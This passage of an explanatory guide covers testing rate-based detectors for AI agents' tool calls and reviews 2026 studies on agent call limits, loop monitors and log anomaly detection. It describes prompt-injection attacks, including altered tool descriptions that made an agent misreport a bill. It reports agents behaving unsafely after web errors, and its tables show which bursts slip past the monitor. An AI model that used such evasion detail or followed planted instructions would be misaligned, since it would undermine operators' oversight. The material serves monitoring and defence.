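An agent that makes a steady 4 exports a minute stays under a limit of 4.9 even if the threshold is secret. The operator should therefore work out the largest possible loss as if the threshold were public, and tighten the limits or the permissions if that loss is too high. Randomly changing the threshold to make it harder to guess is a poor substitute, because it makes false alarms harder to predict and past alerts harder to compare.

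## Testing the detector and reading published results

A company can test its detector on old logs before anyone relies on it. Replaying the logs shows how many alerts the staff would have received, and adding artificial bursts of calls shows which bursts the detector would have caught.

### Replaying the log in order

Suppose the company with 200 agents has eight weeks of logs. It builds the baselines from the first four weeks, chooses the limit using the next two, and keeps the last two for the final test. In that test, the detector scores each minute using only the records that had arrived by then. A batch of records that reached the live system ten minutes late should also arrive ten minutes late in the replay.

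With a budget of 20 false alarms a day, the last two weeks should produce about 280 alerts. If alerts were independent, the total would usually fall between 247 and 313. In practice, alerts cluster, so the range is somewhat wider. A total far above it means that the limit produces more false alarms on new data than budgeted, or that the log contains real incidents. Somebody has to read the alerts to find out which, and some will stay unclear, as 26 of Snowflake's 610 flagged sessions did.

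Two weeks is too short to test each function separately. With 3,000 combinations of agent and function sharing the alert budget, each should produce only 0.09 alerts in that time. The operator can only check the total and look for agents that produce far more than their share.

Splitting the minutes into baseline and test sets at random, instead of by time, makes the detector look better than it is. Suppose an agent's workload grows in the last two weeks, from 1.6 exports a minute to 4. With a baseline from the earlier weeks, the detector raises an alert at 11 exports in a minute, which the busier agent reaches about four times a day. With a random split, a quarter of the baseline comes from the busy weeks, so the threshold rises to about 17 exports and the test shows less than one false alarm a year. The live detector couldn't have used those later minutes, so it would have raised about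 four false alarms a day.

### Adding bursts of several sizes

Most logs contain too few real incidents to measure how many the detector catches, so the company has to add simulated ones. The best way is to insert bursts of extra records into the log alongside the agent's normal calls, because this also tests the counting step. Each burst should go into a fresh copy of the log, or the first would raise the baseline for the next.

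Each set of extra calls should start at a random time. The table shows what happens when the agent in the running example makes extra exports, evenly spaced over 60 seconds, and the detector raises an alert at 11 exports in a clock minute. The results hold if the normal exports follow a Poisson distribution.

| Extra exports in 60 seconds | Caught if the burst starts on the minute | Caught if it starts at a random second |
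|---|---|---|
| 8 | 22% | 5% |
| 10 | 80% | 24% |
| 12 | 100% | 52% |
| 16 | 100% | 88% |
| 20 | 100% | 99.8% |

If every test burst started on the minute, the detector would appear to catch every burst of 12 extra exports, when it really catches about half of these bursts. If every burst had 100 extra exports, the detector would catch them all regardless of when they started, and the company wouldn't learn at what sizes it starts to fail. The test should therefore include sizes ranging from bursts the detector nearly always misses to bursts it nearly always catches. It should also include long, slow increases if the company uses hourly counts or CUSUM.

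The number of bursts also affects how precisely the test measures the detection rate. If the detector catches 52 out of 100, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 42% to 62%. With 400 bursts, the uncertainty falls to about 5 percentage points in either direction.

For a burst that continues, the company should also measure the delay between the first extra call and the alert. Suppose the agent keeps making 12 extra exports a minute, and the detector scores each minute 30 seconds after it ends. On average, the alert comes about 100 seconds after the first extra export, and by then the agent has made about 20. This delay doesn't include the time until a person reads the alert.

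The company should calculate precision from its own estimate of how often real bursts occur, because the number of bursts it adds to the test changes the result. If it adds 400 bursts of 12 exports, the detector catches about 206 and raises 280 false alarms, so precision is 42%. But if such a burst really happens once a week, the detector will catch about one every two weeks. With the same 280 false alarms, precision will be 1 / 281, or 0.4%.

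### Comparing the score with simpler rules

A fixed limit or a percentile rule is easier to build and explain, so the z-score is worth using only if it performs better. The comparison is fair only if all the rules produce about the same number of false alarms, since any rule catches more bursts when it raises more alerts.

The next table compares four rules on three functions. Two are exports with a mean of 1.6 a minute, one steady (a variance of 1.6) and one clumpy (a variance of 4.8). The third is searches, with a mean of 10 a minute and a Poisson distribution. The first three rules use the lowest limits that keep each function to at most one false alarm in 216,000 minutes, or 20 a day for the whole company. The last column gives the share of bursts caught when the steady agent makes 12 extra exports, starting at a random second.

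| Rule | Steady exports: alert at | Clumpy exports: alert at | Searches: alert at | Bursts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail probability | 11 | 29 | 28 | 52% |
| Plain z-score above 12.1 | 17 | 29 | 49 | 0.3% |
| One fixed limit | 29 | 29 | 29 | 0% |
| More than the highest count in four weeks (typical values) | 10 | 26 | 27 | 68% |

The plain z-score does badly because one threshold has to suit all three functions. The clumpy exports need a threshold of about 12, which is far too high for the other two. A separate threshold for each function would solve this, but most functions have too few extreme minutes in their history to set one reliably.

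The strictest form of the percentile rule, used here, comes closest to the tail probability without assuming any distribution. It catches more of these bursts but raises more false alarms, up to about 107 a day across the company. The operator can't make it stricter without a longer history, and a single old burst would raise the limit for four weeks. It may still be the better choice for a company that can handle 107 alerts a day.

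The company should test rules and settings on the middle two weeks only. Suppose it compares twenty settings that all truly catch 52% of bursts, testing each on a different set of 100 bursts. The luckiest setting will appear to catch about 61%. If the company used the final two weeks to choose that setting, it would have no unused data left with which to discover that the improvement was luck.

### Limits on the number of calls in a task

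Three studies from 2026 test detectors that resemble this one. None of them applies a z-score to calls per minute, so their results can't replace a company's own test, but they provide evidence on whether call counts contain a useful signal.

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that limits what an agent can do during one task. Some limits come from the user's request, such as an allowed email recipient or a maximum number of messages. Others come from past runs of similar tasks. A language model sorts requests into categories, such as payments or scheduling, and for each category the system allows only the tools that appeared in past runs. It also caps total calls, write or execute calls (those that change data or contact someone outside), and tokens (the units of text the model processes), each at the 95th percentile of the past runs.

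When a call would exceed one of the three limits, the system holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider whether the user's request requires it. The system then raises that limit by half to avoid interrupting the agent again at the same level of activity. With a limit of 20 calls, it would hold the 21st, 31st, 46th, 68th and 102nd calls. If the agent confirmed each one, all of them would go through. About 5% of normal runs should exceed each limit, which would be far too many alerts for a person to read. Here the agent responds to the alerts instead, so false alarms are much less of a problem.

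The researchers tested the system on benchmarks in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. AgentDyn has open-ended tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. The Telecom tasks are part of DTap, a larger benchmark. The table shows the effect of adding the controls one after another.

| Controls | AgentDyn: attacks that succeed | AgentDyn: tasks completed under attack | AgentDyn: tasks completed without attack | Telecom: attacks that succeed | Telecom: tasks completed under attack | Telecom: tasks completed without attack |
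|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 55.1% | 68.3% | 42.3% | 80.6% | 75.5% |
| User's limits on single calls | 22.4% | 59.4% | 65.0% | 17.2% | 79.3% | 71.8% |
| Plus user's limits on totals | 9.1% | 63.0% | 65.0% | 14.7% | 78.5% | 71.8% |
| Plus allowed tools | 5.9% | 63.6% | 70.0% | 6.4% | 77.0% | 70.0% |
| Plus learned limits on calls and tokens | 1.4% | 57.3% | 63.3% | 6.4% | 79.2% | 72.7% |

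On AgentDyn, the learned limits stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that had got past the other controls. This is unlikely to be chance, since the attack success rate had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points over five runs of the full system. But the agent also completed fewer tasks. Its completion rate without attacks fell from 70.0% to 63.3%, though this drop is uncertain because the margin of error is about 12 points.

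On Telecom, the learned limits stopped no further attacks. The remaining attacks seem to have worked by altering the agent's tool descriptions, because restoring the originals reduced attack success to zero. In a later test, an attacker who knew about the defence used an altered description to make an agent report a bill of $75.89 as $80.00. The agent looked up the correct customer's bill in the normal way, so call counts could not have revealed the problem.

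The choice of percentile made little difference. On AgentDyn, attack success was 1.1% with the 80th percentile, 1.4% with the 95th and 1.0% with the highest past value. On Telecom, it was 6.8%, 6.4% and 6.4%. In runs without attacks, the agent completed fewer tasks as the limits rose, from 66.7% to 61.7% on AgentDyn and from 73.6% to 70.9% on Telecom. Looser limits should interrupt less normal work, so these differences are probably mostly noise.

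The AgentDyn results may be so close because each category had few past runs. With fewer than 20 past runs in a category, the system's 95th percentile is the highest past value. The margins of error suggest about 20 attack-free tasks in each AgentDyn domain, which the researchers then divided into categories. If they ran each task once, the last two settings were identical, and the test provides little evidence about which percentile is best.

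The system also helped when nobody was attacking. The researchers repeated two tests from *Agent Meltdowns*, in which ordinary web errors lead agents into unsafe behaviour. Without a defence, unsafe behaviour occurred in 10 of 12 runs after a "not found" error and in 2 of 18 after a "too many requests" error. With all the controls, it occurred in no runs, and the agent still completed every task that had no error. These tests don't show how much of the improvement came from the call limits.

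The most relevant finding for a per-minute detector comes from comparing AgentDyn runs with the same user request, with and without an attack. The attacked runs made more calls in total, made more write or execute calls, and used more tokens, and the difference was largest among the most active runs. This supports the idea that hijacked agents often do more than usual, and also supports scoring short-lived agents by their total calls per task.

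The success rates don't carry over to a z-score on calls per minute, because a task can exceed its total without any unusual minute, and a burst can stay within the total. Du and colleagues also put an attack into every attacked run, so their figures give no precision at a realistic base rate. They divided the data by user request instead of by time, which tests the limits on new requests but not on an agent whose behaviour has changed since the baseline. The AgentDyn results come from an older model, GPT-4.1. The same attacks all failed against GPT-5.4, even without a defence.

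### A rate that looked better than it was

A monitor can also measure loops, another kind of repeated behaviour. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) turns records of past runs into a map of which action follows which. One of the paper's monitors uses this map to flag a run if it has visited a minimum number of different states and its cycle rate, a measure of looping, exceeds 0.778.

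The researchers tested the monitor on runs of SWE-agent, a program that fixes reported software faults. The monitor had a precision of 85.9% and a recall (the share of failed runs it caught) of 95.5%, and it raised its alerts after 32% of the run on average. But 84.3% of the runs failed, so flagging every run would have given a precision of 84.3% and a recall of 100%. The researchers point out that the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.904 for the monitor and 0.914 for flagging every run.

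The published figures also imply that the monitor had a false alarm rate of 84%. Out of 1,000 runs, 843 would fail and the monitor would catch 805 of them. At a precision of 85.9%, it would flag 937 runs in total, including 132 of the 157 good ones. If only 5% of runs failed, the same monitor would have a precision of about 6%.

On airline customer-service tasks from another benchmark, the monitor's F1 score was 0.776 after 56% of the run. Without the failure rate for those tasks, we can't tell whether the monitor worked better or worse there. A fairer measure is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For SWE-agent, this probability was 0.66 around the time of the monitor's alerts, so the signal is real but weak.

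On completed SWE-agent runs, a simple count of run length scored 0.659 on the same measure. Adding the mix and variety of actions raised this to 0.720, and the map's more detailed features scored 0.799. The map's advantage was smaller when the same simple classifier was used for both kinds of features, with the map's features scoring 0.813 and a fuller set of sequence features scoring 0.793.

Counts therefore help predict failure, but Cho and colleagues mostly studied whether agents completed their tasks. A coding agent can fail harmlessly, or copy data it shouldn't while completing its task. The study's results are a reason to record the order of calls as well as the number, but they don't provide a threshold for exports per minute.

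### A statistical detector on login records

Henshaw and Karmakar (2026), in *From Noise to Signal*, tested the anomaly detector in OpenSearch, software for searching and analysing logs, against labelled security events. They used virtual machines to create normal and suspicious logins and grouped the activity into 75 scenarios, 51 of them anomalous. The detector learns the usual pattern of measurements such as the number of failed logins in an interval, and scores how far new values depart from it. It uses Random Cut Forest, so its scores aren't z-scores, but like z-scores they depend on comparing new counts with old ones.

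The detector caught 13 of the 51 anomalous scenarios and raised no false alarms on the 24 normal ones. It caught 3 of the 20 mildest anomalies and 10 of the other 31. One of the mild scenarios was a few failed logins followed by a successful one from the same address. This is suspicious because of the order of events, even though the number of events may be ordinary.

The detector's lack of false alarms in 24 normal scenarios is weak evidence that its false alarm rate is low. A detector that flags 12% of normal scenarios would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 24. At that rate, the company with 4.32 million tests a day would get more than 500,000 false alarms a day. The researchers also deliberately included more anomalies than a real network would have, so the detector's 100% precision in the test can't be used to estimate its precision in normal use.

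Wazuh, a security-monitoring system that uses fixed rules, did about as well as the statistical detector. It caught 16 of the 51 anomalies and raised one false alarm. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B caught 45 and raised two false alarms. However, the model received a written description of each scenario and a list of suspicious signs to look for, such as repeated sequences and changing addresses. This gave it information that the counts didn't contain, and the test doesn't show how well it would have done with the raw log.

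The 25% detection rate is specific to these login scenarios and this detector. But a z-score on calls per minute also misses suspicious activity that occurs at a normal call rate. The company's own test should therefore include some harmful tasks that need only a few calls, and report those results separately from the results for bursts.
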